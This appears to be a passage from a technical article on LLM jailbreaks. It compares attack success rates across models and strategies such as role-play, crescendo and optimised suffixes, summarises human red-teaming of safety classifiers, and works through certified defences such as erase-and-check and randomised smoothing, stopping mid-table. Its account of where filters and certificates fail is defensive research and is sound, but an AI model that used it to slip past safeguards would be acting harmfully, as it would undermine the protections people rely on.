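GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 was more than twice as vulnerable in conversation. The rate for conversations is the share of individual attacks that succeeded. Conversations averaged nearly five attacks each, so the share of conversations with at least one successful attack was probably higher.

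Attacks on all three Amazon models succeeded less often in multi-turn conversations than with single prompts, by 26 to 35 percentage points, so conversation did not consistently make models easier to jailbreak. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap reflects the choice of material as well as the number of turns. Conley and Chang also chose their single prompts partly because they were effective, so the rates are not estimates of what happens in ordinary use.

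Role-play was the most successful of the five conversational strategies, with a success rate of 29.9% across all models. Crescendo, in which the attacker begins innocently and escalates step by step, was the least successful, at 20.0%. The persona prompt, which dominated the collections of 2023, was evidently still among the better options three years later. But the model mattered far more than the strategy. Within each strategy, success rates differed by at least 79 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models.

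The comparison between the two Grok configurations is the cleanest in the study because both are the same model facing the same tests. Letting the model reason before answering halved the jailbreak success rate in conversation. Users of a product built on the model usually cannot tell which setting is on.

Cisco tested the models without the filters and instructions that a company might add to a finished product. Conley and Chang also took the success and failure labels from Cisco's existing evaluation process without rechecking them. These rates are therefore hard to compare with FAR.AI's, which come from tests of complete commercial services and use a stricter definition of success.

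### Testers who keep trying

The UK government's AI Security Institute lets expert testers work on a model for as long as they find useful. Its testers examined GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks and found a universal jailbreak. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools over many turns. FAR.AI, by contrast, ran its 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain.

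Penligent, a security company, writes that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch. Penligent cites OpenAI's system card, the document that describes the model's safety testing. Some of the jailbreaks took only hours to develop, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking skills intact, which fits the newer finding that jailbroken models keep their abilities. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks testers reported, but the institute expected further work to turn up similar ones.

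These findings are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of zero successes on GPT-5.6 Sol, because the tests differed in several ways. FAR.AI tested the public service in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had blocked the attacks found before launch. It sent each attack as a chat message with at most a few scripted follow-ups, while the institute's jailbreaks worked in long tasks with tools. Most importantly, the institute's testers could study the safeguards and change their approach. A fixed list of 1,500 attacks shows how well a model resists techniques already in circulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol resists them well, but the list doesn't test the model against a skilled person who has a few days to work on an attack.

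Automated testing has the same limitation, even on a large scale. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 graphics processors to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before release, but the institute's people still found their own.

Xander Davies, who leads this kind of testing at the institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team has broken the safeguards of every frontier model it has examined, but that the work has become significantly harder as developers have invested in defences. A success rate of 100% can therefore hide progress, since it does not distinguish between a jailbreak that takes minutes and one that takes weeks.

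More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses attacks collected from public competitions and reports the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan added both models to the tracker in November 2026.

Even at rates this low, an attacker who keeps trying can have a good chance of success. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. For 50 attempts, this is about 51% for the OpenAI model and 95% for Google's. Real attempts are not independent, because similar prompts tend to fail together, and a company may suspend an account that keeps trying. Still, more attempts do make success more likely. iAfrica's *New Independent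 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

### Filters tested by people

Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the best safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed one of the first such defences, Constitutional Classifiers, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It has two safety filters, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

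*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the system, and none found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as those of an unprotected model. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

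So the 3,000 hours and the low refusal rate come from different versions of the system. When Anthropic opened the revised version to the public for a week in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, so that a user cannot hide the harm by splitting it between the two. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The system needs about a fortieth of the computing power it would take to run a full-sized filter of this kind on everything. It refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and it held up well in more than 1,700 hours of testing by people.

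Hours of testing by motivated people are better evidence of a defence's robustness than tests against a list of known attacks, but many published defences have never been tested this way. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined a dozen such defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most were originally reported to stop almost all attacks, but they failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Human competitors were especially effective, and succeeded in cases where automated attacks had failed.

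## Certificates obtained by erasing tokens

Even thousands of hours of testing cannot rule out an attack that nobody tried. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check, which they describe as the first jailbreak defence to come with a proof. If an attacker disguises a harmful request by adding tokens, deleting those tokens restores the original request. The defender does not know which tokens to delete, so the defence tries every possibility up to a fixed limit.

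### The procedure

Deleting a fixed number of words can remove part of the request itself, so erase-and-check tries every length. Against suffixes, it works as follows:

1. The defender chooses a maximum erase length $d$.
2. A safety filter reads the whole input.
3. The filter then reads the input without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to $d$.
4. If the filter flags any of these texts, the system refuses. Otherwise the input goes to the model.

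Suppose a filter is meant to catch requests for bread recipes but misses them when they end in nonsense words. Each word counts as one token, and $d$ is 4.

| Words erased | Text that the filter reads | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Explain how to bake bread purple seven lamp | safe |
| 1 | Explain how to bake bread purple seven | safe |
| 2 | Explain how to bake bread purple | safe |
| 3 | Explain how to bake bread | harmful |

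The system refuses after the fourth check because one correct verdict from the filter is enough, even though the first three were wrong. The next remainder, "Explain how to bake", might have looked harmless, but the system would still have refused.

### The proof

Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the filter flags a text $x$ and 0 if it does not, and let $E_i(x)$ be $x$ without its last $i$ tokens. Erase-and-check returns

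$$\mathrm{EC}(x) = \max_{0 \le i \le d} h(E_i(x)),$$

which is 1 if the filter flags at least one of the texts. Now suppose the attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request $P$. One of the deletions removes exactly $|\alpha|$ tokens, which leaves $P$. The filter therefore reads the original request at some point, and

$$\mathrm{EC}(P+\alpha) \;\ge\; h(P) \qquad \text{whenever } |\alpha| \le d .$$

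Averaging over a set of harmful requests gives Kumar and colleagues' theorem that the share of attacked requests erase-and-check detects is at least the share of plain requests the filter detects. The inequality holds for each request separately, so choosing a different suffix for each one doesn't help the attacker. If the filter's verdicts vary from run to run, as a language model's can, the same argument applies to the probability that it flags a request.

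To compute the certificate, a defender only has to run the filter on plain harmful requests, without any attacks.

The certified share stays the same as attacks get longer because it equals the filter's score on plain requests, which does not depend on $d$. Raising $d$ extends the guarantee to longer suffixes, but the filter has to check more texts. Each extra text takes time and adds another chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake. A filter that flagged everything would have a perfect certificate, so the certified share means little without the false alarm rate.

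The proof works because a single flag is enough. Kumar and colleagues compared this rule with a majority vote over the same texts, a simple form of randomised smoothing. If the filter flags $s$ of the texts when it is given the plain request, the longest suffix that the vote could certify is at most

$$\min\big(s-1,\ \lfloor d/2 \rfloor\big).$$

A short request may stop looking harmful once it loses a few words, so $s$ can be small. The single-flag rule doesn't guarantee that a harmless prompt will still be classified as harmless under attack, because an attacker could add words that make it look harmful. Kumar and colleagues accept this, since users have little reason to get their own harmless prompts refused.

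### Additions in the middle of a request

Deleting tokens from the end does not help if the attacker adds them in the middle, as in "Explain how purple seven lamp to bake bread". For this case, called insertion, erase-and-check tries deleting each unbroken block of up to $d$ tokens. In the most general case, called infusion, the attacker scatters tokens through the request, and the defence tries deleting every set of up to $d$ tokens.

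The proof is the same each time, because one of the deletions removes exactly what the attacker added. It still holds if the addition splits one of the request's own tokens, since the defence turns the remaining tokens back into text before the filter reads them. The number of remainders the filter has to read differs enormously. In the table, $n$ is the number of tokens in the input, and the last column gives the number of remainders for the eight-word bread example with $d = 3$.

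| Threat model | What the attacker may add | Growth in remainders | Eight-word example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | One block at the end | $d$ | 3 |
| Insertion | One block anywhere | $nd$ | 21 |
| Several insertions | $k$ blocks anywhere, each of up to $d$ tokens | $(nd)^k$ | at most 576 for two blocks |
| Infusion | Up to $d$ separate tokens anywhere | $n^d$ | 92 |

Kumar and colleagues classify GCG and AutoDAN as suffix or insertion attacks. They knew of no existing attack that required the infusion version, and included it to show that the method could handle new threat models.

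### Detection, false alarms and running time

One of the two filters the researchers tried was Llama 2, instructed to label each request harmful or not harmful. They told it to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear or incomplete, which helps because erasing tokens produces many fragments.

The other filter was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained as a classifier on 400 AdvBench requests and 400 harmless prompts. They also added shortened versions of the harmless prompts so that the filter would learn to pass fragments. They did not add shortened harmful requests, because part of a harmful request may be harmless.

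Llama 2 detected 92% of the 520 plain AdvBench requests, so 92% is also the certified share. Its classifications vary, so the researchers estimated this figure from 60,000 samples. DistilBERT detected all 120 requests kept out of its training, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%. The test requests also came from the same benchmark as the training requests, so the filter could do worse on unfamiliar kinds of harm.

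Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT filter when it was used without erasing, and 12-token suffixes made it label every harmful request safe. Erase-and-check with the same filter is guaranteed to catch these attacks on any request that the filter recognises as harmful without the suffix, provided $d$ is at least 12.

To measure false alarms, the researchers had ChatGPT write 520 harmless prompts. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version passed 97% of them. The DistilBERT version passed 98% of the 120 prompts it was tested on and ran up to 20 times faster. The table gives the DistilBERT version's results for the other two threat models, with running times on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

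| Threat model | Maximum tokens erased | Harmless prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| Insertion | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Insertion | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Infusion | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Infusion | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Infusion | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

With Llama 2, the researchers could test far fewer tokens. They stopped at 12 for insertion, beyond which accuracy and running time got significantly worse, and at three for infusion.

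Infusion times rise steeply with the number of subsets to check. A 14-token prompt, about the average length in this test, leaves 105 subsets when the defence erases up to two tokens, 1,470 for up to four and 6,475 for up to six. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, and its errors were independent, the defence would reject about 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and almost all of them with 6,475. DistilBERT wrongly flagged only one of the 120 prompts with up to six tokens erased, so its training on fragments probably helped a great deal.

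The insertion results look better than they are. Running time hardly changes between limits of 10 and 30 tokens because most of the test prompts are too short for the higher limit to matter. Once $d$ exceeds the length of the prompt, no tokens are left to erase. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about false alarms on longer harmless prompts, which would produce many more remainders. The ordinary prompts that Shen and colleagues collected averaged roughly 370 tokens.

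### What the proof requires

For an attack within the limit $d$, the proof rests on two conditions:

- The original request appears intact in the input, so that deletion alone can recover it.
- The filter recognises that request when it stands alone.

The Llama 2 filter misses 8% of the plain requests, and for those there is no guarantee against even a one-token attack. The certificate also requires the request to appear intact, so it doesn't cover the original request once someone translates it, encodes it or replaces a word, because erasing tokens can't restore the original wording. The defence may still work if the filter flags the altered request as harmful. The proof then applies with the altered request as $P$, and the certificate covers additions to it.

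In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested the suffix version of erase-and-check against 100 publicly available jailbreaks, including role-play and persona prompts, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average without a defence and 13.16% with erase-and-check, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues conclude that the harmful intent is spread through the whole prompt, so no deletion uncovers a clean request.

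That explanation is plausible for a story whose plot conveys the request. But many persona prompts contain the request word for word, usually after the character description. Deleting from the end then removes the request before the persona. The insertion version might have recovered some of these requests, though with much more computation, so the experiment does not show that the requests were missing.

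Without a defence, four of the six models refused every prompt. With erase-and-check, attacks on one of those four, DeepSeek-R1, succeeded 11% of the time. A defence that only blocks inputs cannot make a model more willing to comply, so the increase probably comes from randomness in the replies or from how the researchers implemented the defence. On Granite 4.1, the most vulnerable model, attack success fell from 56% to 43%. In this study, the suffix version seems to do little against such prompts, but this does not contradict the theorem, which does not cover them.

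### Added words that remove the harm

Words added to a harmful request can make it harmless instead of disguising it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a request for bomb-making instructions followed by four tokens telling the model not to answer. A person would consider the whole message benign, but erase-and-check would refuse it because erasing the four tokens leaves the original request. Chen and colleagues treat the method's certified radius as infinite, since the defender can make $d$ arbitrarily large, and argue that such a large radius may be undesirable.

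Refusing that message would do no harm, since its writer doesn't want an answer. But the theorem also guarantees a refusal for prompts that people have good reasons to write, if the filter recognises the harmful part and the rest is no longer than $d$. For example, "How do I build a bomb shelter" is a harmful request followed by one more word, and a moderator might paste in a threatening message to ask whether it breaks a website's rules.

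A more accurate filter would not solve this problem, because the refusal happens when the filter correctly labels the shorter text harmful. The problem is worse in the infusion version. With a large enough $d$, it would refuse a long document that contained the words of a harmful request in the right order, even if they were pages apart.

The tests on harmless prompts probably missed this problem almost entirely. The published examples ask about topics like solar energy, Halloween traditions and the life of Marie Curie, so the pass rates of 97% and 98% do not measure how often the defence would refuse people who write about dangerous subjects for legitimate reasons. A smaller $d$ would reduce these refusals but leave more attacks outside the guarantee.

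### Faster versions without a certificate

Kumar and colleagues also designed three variants that need less computation, all using the DistilBERT filter. None has a certificate, because none is guaranteed to check the remainder that equals the original request. The researchers tested them on GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens.

RandEC checks a random sample of the remainders. With a sample of 30%, it detected more than 90% of the attacked requests in under 0.03 seconds each. The sample includes the original request only 30% of the time, so most of these detections must have come from other remainders. Removing part of an optimised suffix evidently often stops it from working.

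In each round, GreedyEC deletes the token whose removal gives the text the highest harmfulness score from the filter. After nine rounds, it detected more than 94% of the attacked requests and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the harmless prompts. It requires no assumption about where the attacker added tokens, and the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the prompt and the number of rounds.

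GradEC uses gradients, which measure how the filter's output responds to small changes in its input, to search for the best set of tokens to erase. It detected 76% after 100 rounds.

The attacks in these tests targeted only the filter and were not designed to get past the added erasing step. The perplexity filter that Chen and colleagues tested did far worse once the attack accounted for it, which is a reason to be cautious about such figures.

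*Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) proposes another approach without a certificate, which looks for suspicious suffixes and removes them before the prompt reaches the model. The paper criticises erase-and-check for running the model many times and for a guarantee that might not cover very long or multi-part prompts. It also says that erase-and-check requires exponential computation, which is true of the infusion version but not of the suffix version.

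### Random deletion and edit distance

Erase-and-check covers only additions. To account for an attacker who also removes or replaces words in the request, the threat model must use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Chen and colleagues, whose own certificates don't cover insertions or deletions, suggest that randomly inserting or deleting tokens might help.

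*RS-Del* (2023) had already introduced this kind of certificate for sequence classifiers in general. The method makes many copies of the input, deletes each token in each copy with a fixed probability $\psi$, and classifies the shortened copies. It then chooses a label based on the share of copies that receive each one. *CERT-ED* (2024) applies the same method to the tokens of ordinary text.

Insertions show most simply why random deletion gives a guarantee. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier flags a shortened copy of $x$, and suppose the attacker inserts $r$ tokens to produce $x'$. With probability $\psi^r$, the random deletion removes all of them. What remains is then a shortened copy of $x$, with the same probabilities as if the attacker had done nothing. It follows that

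$$p(x') \;\ge\; \psi^{\,r}\, p(x) .$$

Suppose the system raises the alarm when at least half the copies are flagged. If $\psi$ is 0.9 and the classifier flags every copy of the original, the guarantee covers six insertions, since $0.9^6$ is about 0.53 and $0.9^7$ is about 0.48. The argument for deletions and substitutions is longer, but it also relies on the fact that two texts that differ by a few edits share most of their tokens, so random deletion can reduce both to the same shorter text.

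*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text, because long texts usually remain recognisable after losing a larger share of their tokens. Inserting text then changes the deletion rate as well as the input, so the simple bound no longer applies. *AdaptDel* derives a new bound by finding the worst classifier consistent with the scores observed on the original text.

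Huang and colleagues tested the method on four text-classification tasks. The median number of texts covered by a certificate was up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods. But the number of possible texts grows very quickly with each edit. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, a single substitution can produce about ten million different texts. At that rate, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

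None of the four tasks involved jailbreaks. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) applies random deletion or masking to jailbreaks, altering the user's message while keeping the system prompt fixed.

Short harmful requests are difficult for random deletion. Guaranteeing detection after 20 insertions under the half-the-copies rule would require $\psi$ to be at least 0.966. On average, only about half a token of a 15-token request would survive in each copy, too little for any filter to recognise. A lower alarm threshold, which *RS-Del* allows, would permit less deletion but risk more false alarms. Erase-and-check can cover 20 added tokens because only one remainder has to contain the whole request, while random deletion requires enough of the copies to look harmful.

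## Certificates obtained by random perturbation

Random deletion is one form of randomised smoothing. A smoothed defence makes many randomly altered copies of an input, runs an ordinary filter or language model on each copy, and combines the results. If $f(z)$ is the score that the ordinary filter gives to a copy $z$, and $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the input $x$ produces that copy, the smoothed score is the average

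$$g(x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, f(z).$$

Two similar inputs produce many of the same copies, and the filter gives a copy the same score whichever input it came from. The more the two sets of copies overlap, the closer their average scores must be, even if the filter is erratic. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this idea in 2019 to certify image classifiers by adding random noise to every pixel.

A defender can't change a word by a small amount, as one can a pixel, so smoothing for text replaces, masks or deletes whole characters or tokens. SmoothLLM's proof depends on an assumption about how attacks behave, while the proof by Chen and colleagues holds for any filter and any attack within the radius.

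### SmoothLLM

Robey and colleagues proposed SmoothLLM in 2023. It exploits the brittleness of GCG suffixes, which often stop working when a few of their characters change. The defence has four steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a random share $q$ of the characters in each.
2. It sends every copy to the language model.
3. A classifier judges whether each reply is a jailbreak.
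4. It takes a majority vote and returns one of the replies on the winning side.

In the "swap" version the changed characters are scattered through the prompt, and in the "patch" version they form one unbroken run.

To calculate how often this works, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is $k$-unstable. Such a suffix fails whenever at least $k$ of its characters change, and works whenever fewer do. Suppose the prompt has $L$ characters, $S$ of them in the suffix, and the swap version changes $M$ characters in each copy. The number that land in the suffix follows the hypergeometric distribution, as if one drew $M$ balls without replacement from an urn of $L$ balls, of which $S$ are marked. The probability that a single copy is safe is therefore

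$$\alpha = \binom{L}{M}^{-1} \sum_{j \ge k} \binom{S}{j}\binom{L-S}{M-j} .$$

The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies are safe, which has probability

$$\sum_{r \ge N/2} \binom{N}{r}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-r}\,\alpha^{r} .$$

Take a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix. If SmoothLLM changes 10% of the characters, it makes 24 changes per copy, and about ten of them fall in the suffix. With ten copies, the formulas give:

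| Changes needed to break the attack ($k$) | One copy is safe | The defence succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86.3% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 58.2% | 80.3% |
| 12 | 25.5% | 8.4% |

Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy. If an attack takes twelve changes to disrupt instead of eight, a nearly perfect defence becomes nearly useless, and adding more copies makes it worse.

Chen and colleagues object that the $k$-unstable assumption already implies robustness. The proof assumes how fragile an attack is and derives the probability of stopping it. It gives no guarantee against a less fragile attack, so it is not a certificate that covers every input in a threat model.

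### Attacks that survive typos

The assumption is plausible for gibberish that a search has tuned character by character, but much less so for readable prose, because a language model can usually recover the meaning of a sentence with several wrong letters. In Shen and colleagues' tests, typos even made an old jailbreak more successful.

The definition is also written for prompts that consist of a harmful request followed by a separate suffix. In a persona prompt, the added text surrounds the request, and much of it is redundant. One could treat all of that text as the attack, but no fixed number of changed characters would reliably disable it, because changing two letters of a crucial word might matter more than changing thirty elsewhere.

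Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, replace the strict assumption with a weaker one. They call a suffix $(k, \varepsilon)$-unstable if a randomly altered copy with at least $k$ changed characters still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero recovers the original guarantee. Otherwise, the probability that one copy is safe is at least $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the original formula's value for $\alpha$. In the example with $k = 8$, allowing $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lowers this bound from 86.3% to 82.0%, and the defence still succeeds at least 99.6% of the time.

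They estimated the new parameter by attacking Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters, and changing more and more characters of the attack. Success fell gradually instead of dropping to zero at some $k$. A curve of the form

$$\text{success rate after } i \text{ changes} \approx a\,e^{-bi} + c$$

fitted every combination of model, attack and perturbation well. The shape has a simple explanation. If each change has an independent probability $p$ of hitting a character that the attack needs, the attack survives $i$ changes with probability $(1-p)^i$, which decays exponentially. The constant $c$ is the success rate that remains however many characters change.

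For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted values were:

| Perturbation | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Changes needed for a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered characters | 0.292 | 0.376 | 0.013 | 6 |
| One unbroken run | 0.165 | 0.112 | 0.043 | about 28, by extrapolation |

Scattered changes work better because they are more likely to hit at least one critical character. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that an organisation could choose an acceptable $\varepsilon$, read $k$ off the curve, and calculate how many copies it needs. For scattered changes with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $k = 6$, they recommend ten copies to reach a 95% success rate, although their formula gives 98.6% with three copies.

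PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off at a higher floor. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's explanation is that PAIR's prompts persuade the model through their meaning, which a few wrong characters leave intact. They conclude that the same guarantee against PAIR requires a larger $k$ or a larger $\varepsilon$. If the floor is higher than the $\varepsilon$ that a defender can accept, no value of $k$ is large enough. The experiment did not include handwritten prompts, but they also rely on meaning, so PAIR is a better guide to them than GCG.

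The weaker assumption fits the data better, but the guarantee is still conditional on the attack. The definition applies to a single suffix, but the curves are averages over many, and an attacker can try several suffixes and keep the one that best withstands changes. The averages also include attacks that seem never to have worked. Extended back to zero changes, the curve for scattered characters starts at about 30%, and it falls to about 4% after six changes. If the suffixes that failed at the start kept failing, roughly one in seven of the working ones survived six changes, well above the $\varepsilon$ of 5%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt the suffix to the defence.

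### A bound for any filter

Chen and colleagues assume nothing about the attack except its size. In the simplest version of their defence, the system independently replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability $\beta$. Suppose the attacker changes $x$ into a text $x'$ of the same length that differs from $x$ in exactly $d$ positions.

With probability $\beta^d$, the masks cover all $d$ of those positions. What remains visible is then identical for $x$ and $x'$, so the filter gives the same average score in both cases. Call that average $s$. In all other cases at least one changed token is visible, and the filter might do anything. Its score lies between 0 and 1, so

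$$g(x) \le \beta^d s + (1-\beta^d), \qquad g(x') \ge \beta^d s .$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the bound:

$$g(x') \;\ge\; g(x) - (1-\beta^d) .$$

The smoothed score can fall by at most $1-\beta^d$, whatever the filter is and whichever $d$ tokens the attacker chooses. The filter raises the alarm when the score reaches $\tau$, so the certificate holds as long as $g(x) - (1-\beta^d) \ge \tau$. Solving for $d$ gives the certified radius

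$$\left\lfloor \frac{\log\,(1 - g(x) + \tau)}{\log \beta} \right\rfloor .$$

The random-deletion bound in the previous section was more generous for insertions, because inserting a token only adds something misleading, whereas replacing one also removes part of the original request.

### Why the threshold has to be tiny

Even if the filter flags every copy of the original request, the bound guarantees a score of only $\beta^d$ after an attack that changes $d$ tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$ and three changed tokens, the guaranteed score is 0.001, so a rule that required half of the copies to be flagged would have no certificate.

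Useful certificates are much easier to obtain for images. Chen and colleagues calculate that the random noise added to a standard test image is about 776 times as large as a typical attack on it, so the noisy copies of the original and attacked images overlap almost completely. An image classifier that is right on 60% of its noisy copies can have a useful certificate with a threshold of one half, while a text filter that is right on 90% of its masked copies has none when $\beta$ is 0.1.

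For the same reason, the certificate covers a safety filter and not the language model's answer. Mathematically, $g$ could be the probability that the model answers safely, but with $\beta = 0.25$ and two changed tokens, the strongest possible guarantee would be a 6.25% probability of a safe answer, which is too weak to be useful. Chen and colleagues also consider certifying that the model won't begin its reply with "sure", the opening that many attacks are optimised to produce. That certificate would not cover attacks that produce a different opening.

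A filter can work with a tiny threshold if it almost never flags a copy of a harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues used a language model as the filter and told it to label anything unclear as safe. They ran it on 100,000 randomly altered copies of prompts from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot questions, and it flagged none. If the true rate of false flags were 0.0046%, the chance of seeing none in 100,000 copies would be only about 1%. They therefore set $\tau = 4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, so the smoothed filter flags a prompt if just one in about 22,000 of its altered copies looks harmful.

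With this threshold and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound gives the following guarantees:

| Tokens changed | Guaranteed score if the filter flags every copy | Most copies the filter may miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.095% |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0054% |
| 5 | 0.00001 | no guarantee |

At five tokens the guaranteed score drops below the threshold, so the largest possible radius is four tokens. To reach that radius, the filter has to recognise the original request in all but about five of every 100,000 masked copies.

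The low threshold also increases the computation needed when the defence is running. Chen and colleagues say that the developer certifies the filter once, after which each user's message needs only a small, fixed number of filter runs. But if an attack has pushed the score down to the threshold, a single run would detect it about once in 22,000 attempts. Detecting it with 99% probability would take about 100,000 runs for one message, so the filter described by the proof would be impractical for ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the need for so many samples limits practical use.

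### The knapsack argument

Chen and colleagues also prove that no one can certify a larger radius from the average score alone. They do this by solving a knapsack problem to find the worst filter consistent with that score.

In the usual version of the problem, someone packs a bag of limited capacity with the items worth most per kilogram. Here the items are all the possible copies, and flagging a copy puts it in the bag. A copy's weight is its probability under the original request, and its value is its probability under the attacked request. The flagged copies must fill the bag exactly, because their total weight is the observed score $g(x)$. The worst filter fills the bag with the least total value, because that total is the score that remains after the attack.

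The worst filter flags masked copies in order of how likely they are under the attacked request relative to the original, starting with the lowest ratio. With masking, this ratio is either 0 or 1. It is 0 for copies of the original request that leave visible a token the attacker will change, since the attacked request can never produce them. These copies have a total probability of $1-\beta^d$ under the original request. Copies in which masks cover every changed position are equally likely under both requests, so their ratio is 1. The worst filter flags all the copies with ratio 0, then enough of the others to bring the total probability under the original request to $g(x)$. It therefore flags the attacked request's copies with probability $g(x) - (1-\beta^d)$, the same as the bound above.

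Such a filter would be very strange, because it would recognise the original request when certain words were visible and miss the harm as often as possible when they weren't. A real filter probably behaves better, but the average score can't rule this one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that future proofs could get larger radii by using more information about the filter, such as a limit on how sharply its output can change. If the filter gives only yes-or-no verdicts, each item must be packed whole or left out, which already improves the bound slightly.

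The same procedure works for other kinds of perturbation, but with more than two likelihood ratios. One alternative replaces tokens with random words from the vocabulary instead of a mask. Chen and colleagues call this the uniform kernel and prove that, for the same score, threshold and $\beta$, its radius is never smaller than that of masking. A random word occasionally matches the attacker's word or the original one, which creates a little extra overlap. This advantage almost disappears with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

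### Certified radii on AdvBench

Chen and colleagues computed radii for AdvBench requests using a million random copies of each. When the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the request, with $\beta = 0.1$, the averages are:

| Perturbation | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Random tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
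| Random characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

The last row applies SmoothLLM's random character changes to a filter and measures the radius in characters. Without the assumption that attacks are fragile, the guarantee for GPT-4o covers fewer than four changed characters on average.

The human ceiling on the radius comes from counting keywords. If changing $K$ words is enough to make a request harmless, a sensible filter can't have a radius above $K-1$. For example, replacing "bomb" with "cake" makes "how to make a bomb" harmless, so the radius should be zero. The formula gives the same limit. With probability $\beta^K$, the masks cover all the keywords and leave the filter nothing to recognise, so the score is at most $1-\beta^K$ and the radius is at most $K-1$.

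The averages for GPT-4o are close to the ceiling, so the short radius for these requests is due more to the requests than to the proof. For longer requests, the averages fall further below the ceiling.

A larger $\beta$ makes the copies of different texts overlap more, but it also hides more keywords. When Chen and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5, the average radius for masking on Llama-3-8B fell from 1.82 to 0.94.

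The radius also depends heavily on how well the system repairs the copies before filtering. The proof holds for any filter, including a repair model followed by a filter. The figures above use a diffusion language model, which learns to reconstruct damaged text. GPT-4o was better at filling in masks and raised the average radius for Llama-3-8B from 1.82 to 2.76. It was less useful with random words, because it couldn't distinguish the original words from the random ones and often replaced harmful words with harmless ones. Vicuna and Llama 3 failed at the repair task altogether, and the radius fell to zero.

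The figure of 2.76 is above the human ceiling of 2.12. Chen and colleagues explain that the ceiling ignores grammar, which GPT-4o uses to work out the missing words. But if the keyword counts are right, a radius above the ceiling means the filter is certain to flag some harmless requests that differ from a harmful one by a few words. A tiny threshold makes this mistake more likely, and tests on ordinary chatbot questions would rarely reveal it.

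Radii are larger when the attacker may only change a suffix. Chen and colleagues add 50 arbitrary tokens to the request, leave a fixed number of tokens at the start untouched, and perturb the rest. A higher $\beta$ then does much less damage, because the untouched part preserves the wording of the request. The table shows the averages for Llama-3-8B and the largest radius the masking formula allows at a threshold of $4.6\times10^{-5}$.

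| $\beta$ | Masked tokens | Random tokens | Largest possible with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
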